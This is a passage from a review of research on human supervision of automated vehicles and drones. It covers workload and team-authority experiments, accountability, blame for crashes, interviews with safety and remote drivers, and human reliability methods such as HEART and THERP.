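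When the number of drones changed by two or four, people tended to rate a given number as harder after a larger group than after a smaller one, but their accuracy showed no clear pattern. When the number changed by eight or more, people were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease, while the differences in their ratings faded.

If this holds for real supervisors, a company that monitored only how busy its staff felt could miss the harm done by suddenly giving someone eight more vehicles. The evidence is thin because the differences were modest and each experiment had fewer than 20 people. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could often detect a lost drone automatically, and that real supervisors would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

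The table shows what researchers measured in the six experiments since 2021.

| Experiment | People | Vehicles per person | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, design exercise | 26 | Several | Understanding of events in recordings |
| Adams and colleagues, robot swarm | 2 | About 100 or more | Estimated workload; ratings of workload, stress and fatigue |
| Adams and colleagues, delivery drones | 6 | About 30 and 76 | Workload, gaze, use of displays, answers to awareness questions |
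| Hunt and colleagues | 34 | 4 to 24 | Accuracy in spotting a lost drone; rated workload |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 | 1 | Rated awareness and workload |
| Xu and colleagues | 6 | Up to 15 | Awareness of the mission and its hazards |

None of the six studies counted disastrous decisions. The swarm exercise and the vest experiment measured only workload and people's ratings of their own state. The other four tested what people noticed, knew or understood, which is closer to the quality of their decisions, and none relied on speed alone. The older missile experiment measured how well people performed their task, but in a simulation. The closest result to a disastrous decision in any of the six was the delivery pilots' failure to stop launching drones in high winds, which the researchers scored as wrong answers to awareness questions.

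## Experiments on teams, authority and accountability

The delivery pilots who were slow to react to high winds each supervised a fleet alone, so it was clear who should pause the launches. In larger organisations this is often unclear, because authority, responsibility and control can belong to different people. Authority is permission to decide, responsibility is being answerable for the outcome, and control is the practical ability to change it.

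### Matching authority, responsibility and control

One rule for designing vehicles that people and software control together is that nobody should have more authority than they have the ability to use, or more responsibility than their authority and ability allow them to meet. Ability here includes information, time and equipment as well as skill. The worst violation would be a car that does all the driving while the person inside carries all the responsibility, but milder mismatches are common.

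| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Authority without ability | The Nogales pilot commanded the drone, but his display did not show that the engine had stopped |
| Ability without authority | The video analysts at Uruzgan saw the vehicles leaving the area, but could only send messages |
| Responsibility without authority | A remote assistant loses her certification for a hurried mistake, although her manager decided how many cars she would serve (hypothetical) |
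| Control with little responsibility | Uber's managers had one operator watch the road alone, but prosecutors charged only the operator |

An organisation may deliberately withhold authority from people who are able to act, because one person needs the final say on whether to strike or take control of a vehicle. This becomes dangerous when that person does not learn what the others know.

People also have to agree on who has control at each moment. If the software has handed the steering to a driver who believes the car is still steering, nobody is steering. Something similar may have happened in Austin, where Tesla's safety monitors let remote drivers hit a fence and a barricade. HAVEit, a European research project on automated cars, guarded against this by keeping the software in charge until the driver put her hands on the wheel, used a pedal or pressed a button. If she did none of these,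 the car stopped itself safely. This safeguard is sensible but incomplete, because a driver can hold the wheel and still expect the car to avoid an obstacle, as some did on Volvo's test track.

The rule cannot always hold. In an emergency a driver may have no time to react, yet designers usually leave her the right to override the car because she is legally expected to stay in charge. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability theory to argue instead for letting the machine take authority on its own initiative. Observation is needed to show how many errors a mismatch causes, since calculations and design rules can show only that it is unwise or unfair.

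### Dividing vehicles by type

To vary authority in an experiment, researchers usually vary which vehicles each person may command. Cummings and Mekdeci did this with teams of three in a simulated rescue mission (*Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, 2009). Gao, Cummings and Solovey later analysed where the teams had lost time (*Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, 2015).

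Each team of three people had nine vehicles. Unidentified contacts appeared on a map, and a scouting vehicle had to visit each one to identify it as friendly or a threat. A rescue vehicle then dropped aid to friendly contacts, and a tactical vehicle neutralised threats. In "functional" teams, one person had all the scouts, another all the rescue vehicles and the third all the tactical ones. In "divisional" teams, each person had one vehicle of each type and could deal with any contact from start to finish. Ten teams tried both arrangements, with 16 contacts that appeared either every 30 seconds or in two bursts. The researchers measured the average time from a contact's appearance until the team had dealt with it.

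The functional teams were faster overall and did especially well when contacts appeared steadily. The divisional teams coped better with bursts, probably because anyone with a free vehicle could respond, whereas in a functional team a burst could overwhelm the one person who had the scouts. The test statistics for these comparisons do not match the significance levels printed beside them, so the direction of the results is safer to rely on than their reported significance. Cummings and Mekdeci also built a computer model that reproduced the results for all four conditions, but they wanted more data before trusting its predictions.

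Much of the divisional teams' lost time came from duplicated work. Two vehicles headed for the same contact an average of about 17 times per session in the divisional teams, compared with about 10 in the functional teams. Two people also tried to work on the same contact 3.4 times per session. This never happened in the functional teams, where it was almost impossible because only one person had the right type of vehicle for each task.

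Some contacts waited while players duplicated one another's work. In one divisional team, a player sent vehicles to four contacts that his teammates had already claimed. For part of that time, five of the team's nine vehicles were idle and another contact still needed a vehicle, but he had not sent it any of his. All three players had authority over every contact, so each could reasonably assume that a teammate was dealing with any given one.

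Teams that sent more chat messages left contacts unassigned for less time, but they did not finish significantly sooner. Because typing messages takes time, Gao and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether a better display could replace some of them. In that experiment, 24 divisional teams of students each tried four versions of the display.

| Display | Average time to deal with a contact | Chat messages per session |
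|---|---|---|
| No aid | 292 seconds | 13.8 |
| Claimed contacts turn small and white | 277 seconds | 5.8 |
| List of unclaimed contacts | 262 seconds | 5.2 |
| Both aids | 242 seconds | 5.0 |

With both aids, teams were 17 per cent faster than with neither and reported slightly lower workload. Marking the claimed contacts greatly reduced duplicated work, while the list alone did little. Participants found the list most useful for noticing new or forgotten contacts. However, no version significantly shortened the time a contact waited before somebody sent a vehicle. The experiment is good evidence that showing who has claimed a task reduces duplication, but weaker evidence that it stops tasks from going unclaimed.

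### Sharing a pool of robots

Sharing a queue shortens waits when requests arrive at random. If two supervisors each have their own queue of 30-second requests and are busy 70 per cent of the time, the formula in the previous section gives a mean wait of 70 seconds. If they share one queue and whoever is free takes the next request, the mean wait falls to about 29 seconds. But the calculation assumes they never both answer the same request and can each deal with any vehicle equally well. A supervisor who receives a second question from a car her colleague has just helped may have to work out the situation from the beginning.

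*Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012) compared two ways for a pair of people to share the supervision of robots. Each of 24 pairs supervised 24 simulated robots searching a disaster site for victims. In "sector" teams, each person had 12 robots and could not see the video from their partner's 12. In "pool" teams, both people saw all the video and could take over any robot their partner was not using. The robots mostly found their own way, but a person had to notice each victim on the video, guide the robot closer and mark the victim's position on a map. Each pair did three 25-minute sessions.

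The two arrangements did not differ significantly in the number of victims found or missed, the number of positions marked wrongly, or the area explored. If sharing made people leave victims to their partners, the effect was too small to detect, or the benefit of a second person watching cancelled it out. With only 24 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

People in the pool teams reported lower workload, including less effort and frustration. Each pair's average workload did not differ significantly between the arrangements, but the busier member of a pool team reported a lower workload than the busier member of a sector team. The number of victims each partner found also differed more in pool teams, probably because a quicker partner took on more of the work, which a fixed division prevents. A simulation in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple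 Robots* supports this explanation, because it fitted the experiment significantly better when it included such "backup" behaviour.

Sharing required more talk, with pool teams communicating for about three minutes per session and sector teams for less than one. Pool teams that talked more made fewer errors in marking victims, perhaps because members corrected each other or because better pairs talk more. Pool teams also deleted somewhat more marks than sector teams, partly because both members could mark the same victim. Sector teams used some of the time they saved to steer robots by hand.

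*Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Wang and colleagues, 2011) also compared assigned robots with a shared pool, in an earlier experiment with the same number of robots. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, performance did not differ significantly and workload was slightly lower with sharing. The similar results are reassuring, but the two experiments used almost the same simulation, with pairs who could speak to each other. A remote-assistance company with dozens of people in several cities cannot rely on colleagues talking in person to prevent confusion.

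### Authority compared with workload

These experiments provide much less evidence on authority than the previous two sections do on workload. A researcher can study workload by giving people more vehicles or more frequent requests without changing what they may decide. A manager can then at least estimate how five more vehicles would affect waiting times.

The team experiments changed other conditions along with authority. A person who commanded only rescue vehicles needed fewer skills than one who commanded all three types, but had to wait for a colleague to identify each contact. The functional teams may have been faster because their members specialised, rather than because everyone knew who was responsible for each task. In the robot search, the pool and sector teams differed in what they could see as well as in what they could command.

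The participants were also equals, whereas rank matters in some more worrying cases from the accident record. For example, somebody else on the scene overrode Army drone pilots, and a commander did not hear from headquarters in time. None of these experiments gave only half of the video analysts the right to stop a strike, or told only half of the safety monitors that they remained in charge while a remote driver steered. Without a comparison of that kind, nobody can say how much unclear authority raises the risk of a disastrous decision. Unclear authority may matter as much as workload, but the evidence comes mainly from accident inquiries, where its effect is hard to separate from that of missing information.

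### Accountability and over-reliance on machines

The evidence on responsibility is more direct. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether people rely less on an automated aid when they know they must answer for their work. Participants could make errors of both omission and commission. Making them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced their over-reliance on the aid.

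The kind of accountability probably matters, because both of these gave people a reason to check the machine, but timing their responses would not. When an employer grades both correctness and speed, as Waymo does, the effect of accountability on checking may depend on which one an assistant worries about more.

Professionals may also respond differently. In a 1998 flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, possibly because they already felt so accountable that the experimenters could add little. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

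Participants in both studies knew in advance that somebody would examine what they did. Neither study tested punishment after an accident. A remote assistant whose errors nearly always go unnoticed has little reason to expect such an examination. Regular reviews of ordinary work would resemble the experiments more closely than severe penalties after the rare decision that ends badly.

### Measuring a person's share of the decision

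A supervisor can answer for a decision on paper and have almost no influence on it. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to measure that influence. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to someone, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. For a machine that sorts cases into two classes and a person who then chooses between two actions, the person's causal responsibility is

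responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X),

where X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's classification. H(X) is the uncertainty about the choice before we know what the machine reported, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know it. The formula therefore gives the fraction of the uncertainty that the machine does not account for. Douer and Meyer measure uncertainty by Shannon's entropy,

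H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each choice. Entropy is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for something certain.

A hypothetical remote assistant approves or reverses the software's proposals. The software proposes "go" half the time and "wait" half the time, and she is equally likely to reverse either. Her final choices are also evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit and her responsibility equals the uncertainty that remains.

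| How often she follows the software | Her causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| Always | 0% |

An assistant who ignored the software and tossed a coin would also score 100 per cent, so the measure reflects independence, not competence. Someone who checked every proposal carefully and always agreed would score zero, the same as someone who approved them all without looking. Because the measure is an average over many decisions, an assistant who reverses one proposal in a hundred scores low, even though that one reversal might save a life.

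In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer had people classify cases with the help of automated aids of varying quality. They compared three versions of responsibility:

- calculated responsibility, the share that a perfectly rational person who knew the aid's accuracy would have
- measured responsibility, the share that participants' actual choices implied
- felt responsibility, participants' own ratings of their contribution.

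The calculated values correlated strongly with both of the others, so people had a reasonable sense of when they mattered more. The main exception was that participants who were bad at the task relied too little on an aid that was much better than they were. They therefore took on more responsibility than was best, which is the opposite of complacency. This may be because each case required a decision, so participants didn't have to watch for rare failures.

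Douer and Meyer conclude that a person working with a far more capable system will contribute little, even if their role is formally important. This is a good reason not to count a human approval step as a safeguard without checking how often the person changes anything. The conclusion applies less to a car that requests help because its interpretation of a scene is uncertain. When the Waymo car in Austin requested help with the school bus, the assistant's answer appears to have determined what the car did next, so the assistant probably contributed a lot to that decision.

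### How people blame drivers and cars

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the most important cases, a person and a machine shared control of the car, with one as the main driver and the other able to intervene. Participants rated how much each deserved blame and how far each had caused the death. The blame and causation ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

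In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the driver who had made the mistake, and blamed a machine about as much as a person. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. Both drivers had made a mistake in these stories, and participants blamed the machine less than the person.

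| Who was driving when both failed to avoid the pedestrian | Average rating of the machine as main or only driver |
|---|---|
| First study: machine, with a second machine as backup | 68.0 |
| First study: machine, with a person as backup | 57.2 |
| Second study: machine alone | 75.6 |
| Second study: machine, with a person as backup | 59.5 |

Participants blamed the machine less when there was also a person to blame, even though the machine did the same thing in both stories of each pair. This also happened when the person was the main driver and the machine was the backup, so the person's role does not explain it. Participants rated the two as equally competent, so a belief that machines are less capable does not explain it either.

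The pattern did not appear in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Where it did appear, blame was reduced but far from eliminated. Awad and colleagues argue that juries might be too lenient towards manufacturers, and that national regulation may therefore control shared driving better than lawsuits. That conclusion goes well beyond the studies, which used short imaginary stories, whereas jurors hear days of evidence and discuss it with one another. But at least one real case fits the pattern. After the Tesla crash near Williston, the press spread a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, and investigators found no evidence for it.

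### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which that person had limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and, with it, the people who designed and managed it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

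One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that began the accident, but newspapers blamed human error.

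Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. For a time, one pilot pushed his control stick forward while another pulled his back. Neither could feel the other's movements through his own stick, so the crash was partly a failure to establish who had control. News coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

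Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation-therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had identified the manufacturer's fault. She infers that an operator is most likely to take the blame straight after a widely reported accident, when the automation has worked as designed and the operator seems to have had a chance to act.

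Some accidents do happen because operators neglect their duties. Elish accepts that the workers at Three Mile Island helped to cause the accident and made it worse, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable. She wrote about the Tempe crash before the NTSB's final report, when it was less clear whether the operator had been looking at Uber's tablet or her own phone. The later evidence makes the operator a poor example of someone without control, since she could have watched the road and would probably have had time to brake. But people can predictably fail to perform a duty even when it is reasonable to impose it, and in that case both the operator and the employer have contributed to the accident.

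### How blame distorts the record of causes

The causes of a crash can overlap, so their shares do not have to add up to 100 per cent. People usually divide blame into shares that do, as a court might assign 70 per cent to a driver and 30 per cent to a manufacturer. If 100 crashes each required both an inattentive driver and a car that failed to brake, removing either factor would have prevented all of them, so each factor has an attributable share of 100 per cent. If investigators recorded only the more blameworthy party in each crash, and chose the driver 70 times, a researcher counting those records would wrongly conclude that better brakes could prevent only 30 of the crashes.

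The rules for approving a machine can also cause an accident to be recorded as the operator's failure. Elish points out that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot cannot make sense of the situation in that time, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the only failure to record is the pilot's. Ford relied on a similar distinction when it responded to the BlueCruise investigation by saying that no equipment failures had been found.

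Fear of blame also affects what people report. The Tempe operator said she had been using the work tablet, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging to most of the officials they briefed. Operators who expect punishment have a reason to play down their own part in a crash, and companies that expect a lawsuit have a reason to emphasise the operator's part. These biases may not cancel out, because companies usually hold more of the evidence. Cabin video can correct an operator's account of where she was looking, but the car has no record of why her managers had her work alone.

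## Interviews with supervisors and expert estimates of error rates

Interviews with supervisors can reveal conditions that vehicles do not record, such as what a manager told a supervisor about braking and what she expected to happen if she made a mistake. Interviews do not show how many errors these conditions cause, so specialists in human reliability try to estimate how much each condition raises the chance of error.

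### When to intervene, and who takes the blame

The fullest account of a test operator's job comes from China, where companies call these operators safety drivers. For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 of them from eight companies between March and July 2022, for about an hour each. Seventeen were still in the job and nine had left. All had supervised Level 3 or 4 cars, mostly on city streets.

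Some of the drivers' companies told them to be slower to take over, because if a driver corrects the car at the first sign of trouble, the engineers never learn what it would have done next. Other companies told drivers to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. At 50 km/h, a driver who waits one extra second to see what the software will do has 14 metres less in which to stop. If she then brakes too late, the car's data will show a slow reaction, and an investigator who doesn't ask what she was instructed to do may blame inattention.

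The drivers said that in an emergency they ignored the company's guidance and took control. This is only partly reassuring, because a driver who has waited as instructed may have too little time left to respond once she recognises the emergency. Chu and colleagues report no case of a company disciplining a driver for stopping a car, so this pressure to delay is the closest thing to a penalty for caution in their interviews.

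The accident rate was the most important measure of a driver's performance, and eight of the 26 drivers said their company would punish or even dismiss them for an accident. Two-thirds thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. Under Chinese traffic law, the driver was also liable for offences caused by the software. One driver's company paid some compensation for fines, but nobody could restore the points he lost on his licence, and a poor record can keep a driver from getting other driving jobs. Some companies also held experienced drivers responsible for accidents caused by new drivers they had trained.

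One driver said that if he took over just before a crash, the company might blame him for helping to cause it, and if he didn't, it might blame him for failing to do his job. Some companies accepted full responsibility for a collision as long as nobody had interfered with the software. This policy is fairer to drivers, but it gives them a reason not to intervene at the last second. The drivers who discussed it said they would intervene anyway, though one added that he could not speak for his colleagues. Few people would tell a researcher that they would let a car crash to avoid blame, so these answers are weak evidence of what drivers do.

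Drivers mentioned pay mainly as a reason to stay. One said the job did not pay very well but covered his needs, and that the insurance and housing fund made it better than driving for a ride-hailing service. Many had few other ways to earn a living. Workers in that position have a reason to accept a bad instruction or keep quiet about a fault, although the study did not compare the errors of better-paid and worse-paid drivers.

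### What drivers did not know about their cars

Several drivers complained that engineers usually gave them only a rough idea of what a software update had changed, so they had to find out on public roads where the car now went wrong. One driver nearly hit an obstacle after a remote engineer told him that a fault had been fixed. Initial training could be strict, and one driver said that about half his group had failed the exams. But companies paid much less attention afterwards to whether drivers still understood what the car could do.

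Knowing about a weakness did not always help. One driver's company had told him that the radar often missed low objects, but he said it was hard to act on this when an obstacle suddenly appeared. He fully learned the lesson only after a scare. His account is consistent with the test-track experiment, where the Volvo employees who hit a garbage bag had also been told what the car could not detect.

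The interview findings on attention conflict with the experimental results. Twenty-four of the 26 drivers said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. Few said that their attention faded, and some said it sharpened over a long drive. They may have stayed alert because their stints rarely exceeded an hour, the streets were busy, and their own safety was at stake. Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that drivers may have been unwilling to admit to neglecting their work. Even short stints don't guarantee attention, since the Uber car in Tempe hit Elaine Herzberg about 40 minutes after it reached public roads.

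### Long hours and tired eyes

Remote drivers also describe a job that demands more concentration than driving. In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 professional remote drivers at five companies, mostly in Germany and the United States, and interviewed four remote drivers at greater length. Eleven of the 16 found the work more stressful than supervising a car from inside it, and none found it less stressful. One driver estimated that 100 kilometres of remote driving through a dense city at 25 km/h felt like 1,000 kilometres at 250 km/h.

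Most interviewees said they never drove for more than two hours at a time and preferred one hour, but experienced drivers sometimes had sessions of up to five hours. Ten of the 16 worked six to eight hours a day, though they spent part of that time on training and tests away from public roads. Long or stressful sessions caused headaches, eye strain and altered perception, and one person felt physically exhausted after six or seven hours even with breaks. One interviewee thought nobody should do more than three two-hour sessions in a day. Another proposal was a law requiring companies to record operators' hours, so that companies could not encourage long hours by offering extra pay.

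An office makes breaks easier because a colleague can take over the vehicle instead of it having to be parked. But one driver could not imagine wanting to change drivers during a trip, because the new driver would need time to understand the situation. Colleagues on a break can also distract those who are still driving.

Fear of blame came up in these interviews too. One remote driver believed that if a component failed in the United States and the car ran someone over, "I'll be the one going to jail." Others worried that an accident would damage their company or the whole industry. But the drivers also said that their companies logged every near miss and discussed it with them. If drivers can report near misses without being punished, these logs should contain errors that are missing from accident files.

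This fatigue may not carry over to remote assistants. Remote drivers judge speed and distance from flat pictures for an hour at a stretch, while assistants have to understand a new scene every few minutes, which may be tiring in a different way. There is little evidence on related jobs. *Navigating the Last Mile*, an interview study on delivery robots, notes that little is known about what operating them is like. The outsourcing company TaskUs interviewed staff who go out to robotaxis in trouble, and reports that they work long hours, face long waits and make serious decisions without backup.

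### Shift work among drone crews

In 2014, Wayne Chappelle, a US Air Force psychologist, and colleagues published *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in United States Air Force "Drone" Operators*. Almost 1,100 crew members answered their survey, about half of those invited. The main causes of work stress they named were too few staff, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours. Roughly one in ten reported a high level of distress.

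Changing the shift schedule does not necessarily reduce fatigue. If a squadron has too few people, a new schedule can only redistribute it. Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed Predator crews again after their unit had changed its shift schedule (*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System Crewmembers*, 2008). Fatigue remained high, with no clear improvement.

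Surveys of this kind record how tired people feel, which may differ from how badly they perform. In a two-month study of eight operators of automated shuttle buses, 27 per cent of shifts came after less than six hours' sleep, but operators reported being clearly sleepy on only 1 per cent of shifts. *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, a 2003 laboratory study by Van Dongen and colleagues, found that people limited to six hours in bed a night for two weeks got steadily worse at tests of attention while feeling only slightly sleepier. Although short sleep may have done the shuttle operators little harm, a company that relies on staff to say when they are tired may miss much of the problem.

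### Who gets interviewed

Chu and colleagues recruited drivers through professional groups, social media and personal contacts, and asked some of those drivers to suggest others. Friends who share a grievance are likely to recommend one another, so the eight drivers who expected punishment for an accident might all have worked for two or three strict companies. Eight out of 26 is therefore a poor estimate of how common such punishment is.

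Hardin and colleagues looked for people whose main occupation was remote driving, so they probably missed those who had left because they could not stand the job. They approached 35 people and heard from 16. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a partly automated driving system, recruited mostly through communities of owners who discuss updates and driving habits. These users probably know more about the software's faults than the average owner, and may like it better.

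Employers also limit what researchers can hear and check. A supervisor who still works for the company risks her job by describing its bad practices. Contract workers may be at greater risk, and *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* reports that Waymo's remote staff include contractors. An outsider who hears a complaint usually cannot check it against the company's records. For example, Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reports that Tesla told Senator Markey the number of times its staff take control of cars is a trade secret. The article quotes Missy Cummings' view that companies hide such figures because they would reveal how limited the cars are. Tesla's stated reason, that rivals would benefit, may also be true.

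These biases do not all distort the accounts in the same direction, since a former employee with a grievance may exaggerate the company's failings. The interviews are most believable when someone admits to something that reflects badly on him, like the driver who sometimes let the car drive badly on an empty road because he was curious.

### Human reliability analysis

Experts can also judge a job from its description. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) consider a private car that has stopped because its software could not continue, and list nearly 30 possible reasons for the stop. A remote operator must work out which applies, check that the cause has gone, and decide whether the car should rejoin the traffic, limp somewhere else or stay put. Kröger and Brettin judge errors rather likely, because the operator may suddenly go from having little to do to having a lot, may be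 working shifts, and may lack reliable data. They expect errors to become less common with experience but give no rates.

Human reliability analysis quantifies judgements like these. Engineers developed it largely for nuclear power stations, to include operators' mistakes in calculations of accident risk. An analyst divides a job into tasks, assigns each a basic error rate, and adjusts that rate for working conditions.

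One of the simplest methods is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British specialist J. C. Williams introduced in the mid-1980s. The analyst first chooses the closest of several general types of task, each with its own basic rate. She then identifies the conditions that make errors more likely. For each one, Williams published a multiplier, which is the most that the condition can raise the error rate. The analyst judges how strongly the condition applies, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and calculates

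error rate = basic rate × product of [(multiplier − 1) × strength + 1],

with one bracket for each condition. A condition that is absent has a strength of 0, so its bracket equals 1 and changes nothing.

Suppose a remote assistant has to say whether a stopped bus is picking up children. An analyst might class this as a routine, well-practised, rapid task that takes little skill, with a basic error rate of 0.02, or one in 50. Other cars are waiting, so the analyst judges that a shortage of time (multiplier 11) applies at a strength of 0.4. It is also entirely unclear whether the assistant or the software should decide (multiplier 1.6), so the analyst gives this condition a strength of 1.

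- Shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- Unclear responsibility: (1.6 − 1) × 1 + 1 = 1.6
- Error rate: 0.02 × 5 × 1.6 = 0.16

The assistant would be wrong about one time in six. The error rate would fall to 0.032 if the assistant had enough time, and to 0.10 if responsibility were clear but time were still short. HEART is useful because a manager can compare remedies in a few minutes, without waiting for an accident.

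The result depends heavily on the analyst, though. If she had rated the shortage of time at 0.2 or 0.6 instead of 0.4, the error rate would have been about 0.10 or 0.22. Williams also gave a range for each basic rate. For this type of task the range is 0.007 to 0.045, which alone would put the error rate anywhere from 0.06 to 0.36. A second analyst might classify reading a street scene as a complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill. The basic rate for such tasks is 0.16, so the same two conditions would give an error rate of 1.28, which is impossible for a probability.

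Multiplying also assumes that the conditions act independently. In a standard example about a plant operator, five conditions raise the basic error rate from 0.003 to 0.27. Two of them are inexperience and misjudging the risk. Inexperienced people are more likely to misjudge risks, so the calculation may count part of the same effect twice.

### How HEART ranks the conditions

Williams' list contains 38 conditions. The table shows those most relevant to supervisors.

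| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with a situation that is important but rare | 17 |
| Shortage of time to detect and correct errors | 11 |
| Important signals hard to pick out from the rest | 10 |
| Operator's idea of the system differs from the designer's | 8 |
| Too much information arriving at once | 6 |
| Poor or ambiguous feedback from the system | 4 |
| Inexperience | 3 |
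| Little or no independent checking | 3 |
| Conflict between immediate and long-term aims | 2.5 |
| Unclear allocation of function and responsibility | 1.6 |
| Low morale | 1.2 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 |

The upper part of the table agrees fairly well with the rest of the evidence. The drivers on Volvo's test track misunderstood what the car would do in a rare situation, and the Nogales pilot could not tell from an ambiguous alarm that his engine had stopped. Disrupted sleep is near the bottom, although the drone crews named rotating shifts as a main source of stress. Both findings can be true if tired people usually manage ordinary tasks, but a multiplier of 1.1 seems far too low for someone who may fall asleep while watching a road.

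Unclear responsibility is also low on the list, although it was close to the centre of the Uruzgan inquiry. The main reason is that HEART estimates the chance that one person will get one task wrong. An assistant looking at a bus who is unsure whether the decision is hers will probably still read the scene correctly most of the time. In the inquiries, unclear responsibility often meant that nobody did a task because each person thought it was somebody else's. An analyst who starts with a list of each person's tasks may miss a task that was assigned to nobody.

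If two supervisors watch the same car independently and each misses one hazard in 100, both will miss the same hazard once in 10,000. But when responsibility is unclear, the second person may rely on the first. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 for nuclear plants, accounts for this dependence. For high dependence, it sets the probability that the second person fails, given that the first has failed, at (1 + N) / 2, where N is the second person's usual error rate.

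| Effect of unclear responsibility | Hazards that both people miss |
|---|---|
| None; they watch independently | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each makes 1.6 times as many errors, as in HEART | about 1 in 3,900 |
| The second depends heavily on the first, as in THERP | about 1 in 200 |
| The second notices only what the first points out | 1 in 100 |

According to HEART's figures, unclear responsibility makes a missed hazard about two and a half times as likely. If it also means that the second check is no longer independent, a missed hazard becomes up to 100 times as likely. Unclear responsibility can also cause conditions that an analyst would score separately. At Uruzgan, for example, a message to stop the strike had to pass through several people, which left less time, and a HEART analyst might record only the shortage of time.

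A multiplier also doesn't reflect how common a condition is. If unclear responsibility affects far more decisions than a shortage of time does, it could have the larger attributable share despite its lower multiplier. Inquiries, by contrast, may overstate the role of unclear responsibility, because confusion over authority is easy to see once investigators have interviewed everyone.

### Methods for ships and fleets

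Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology have developed methods that track what several people and machines do at once. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (Ramos, Thieme, Utne and Mosleh, 2020) describes one for autonomous ships that operators supervise from shore.

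The analyst starts with an event, such as another vessel crossing the ship's path, and draws the possible sequences that lead from it to a safe passage or a collision. For each sequence, she lists side by side what the software and the operator must do, and marks every point where one depends on the other. For example, the operator cannot correct a bad course unless the software has sent the data that would show the course is bad. The analyst then works backwards from each failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it.

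The human tasks follow a model of how control-room crews take in information, decide and act. Mosleh and others had developed it for nuclear plants. A 2024 conference paper applied a crew model to automated driving. Correa-Jullian, Ramos, Mosleh and Ma have also extended the UCLA work to fleets of Level 4 cars. Their analysis includes staff at the company's operations centre as well as whoever helps the individual car.

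This is a better way to study unclear authority than HEART, because the diagram shows when two people share a task or nobody has it. An analyst who had drawn one for Tesla's service in Austin might have asked in advance who should brake while a remote driver was steering and a safety monitor sat in the car. But the diagram shows how an organisation can fail without showing how often each failure will happen, so the analyst still needs error rates to rank the failures. If she borrows those rates from nuclear control rooms, the doubts about them also apply to her ranking.

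### Testing the estimates

Barry Kirwan's *The validation of three human reliability quantification techniques* (1997) is one of the best-known tests of expert estimates of error rates. Thirty assessors, ten for each of three methods including HEART and THERP, took part. They estimated 30 error rates without knowing the true values, which Kirwan had. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38 per cent were within a factor of three. No method was clearly better than the others.

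Kirwan considered this level of accuracy reasonable. An engineer can tolerate a factor-of-ten error when checking whether operators' mistakes matter more than a pump that fails once in a million hours, but a company choosing between two remedies usually cannot. If the bus example's estimate of 0.16 were off by that much, the true rate could be as low as 0.016, or so high that the assistant is nearly always wrong.

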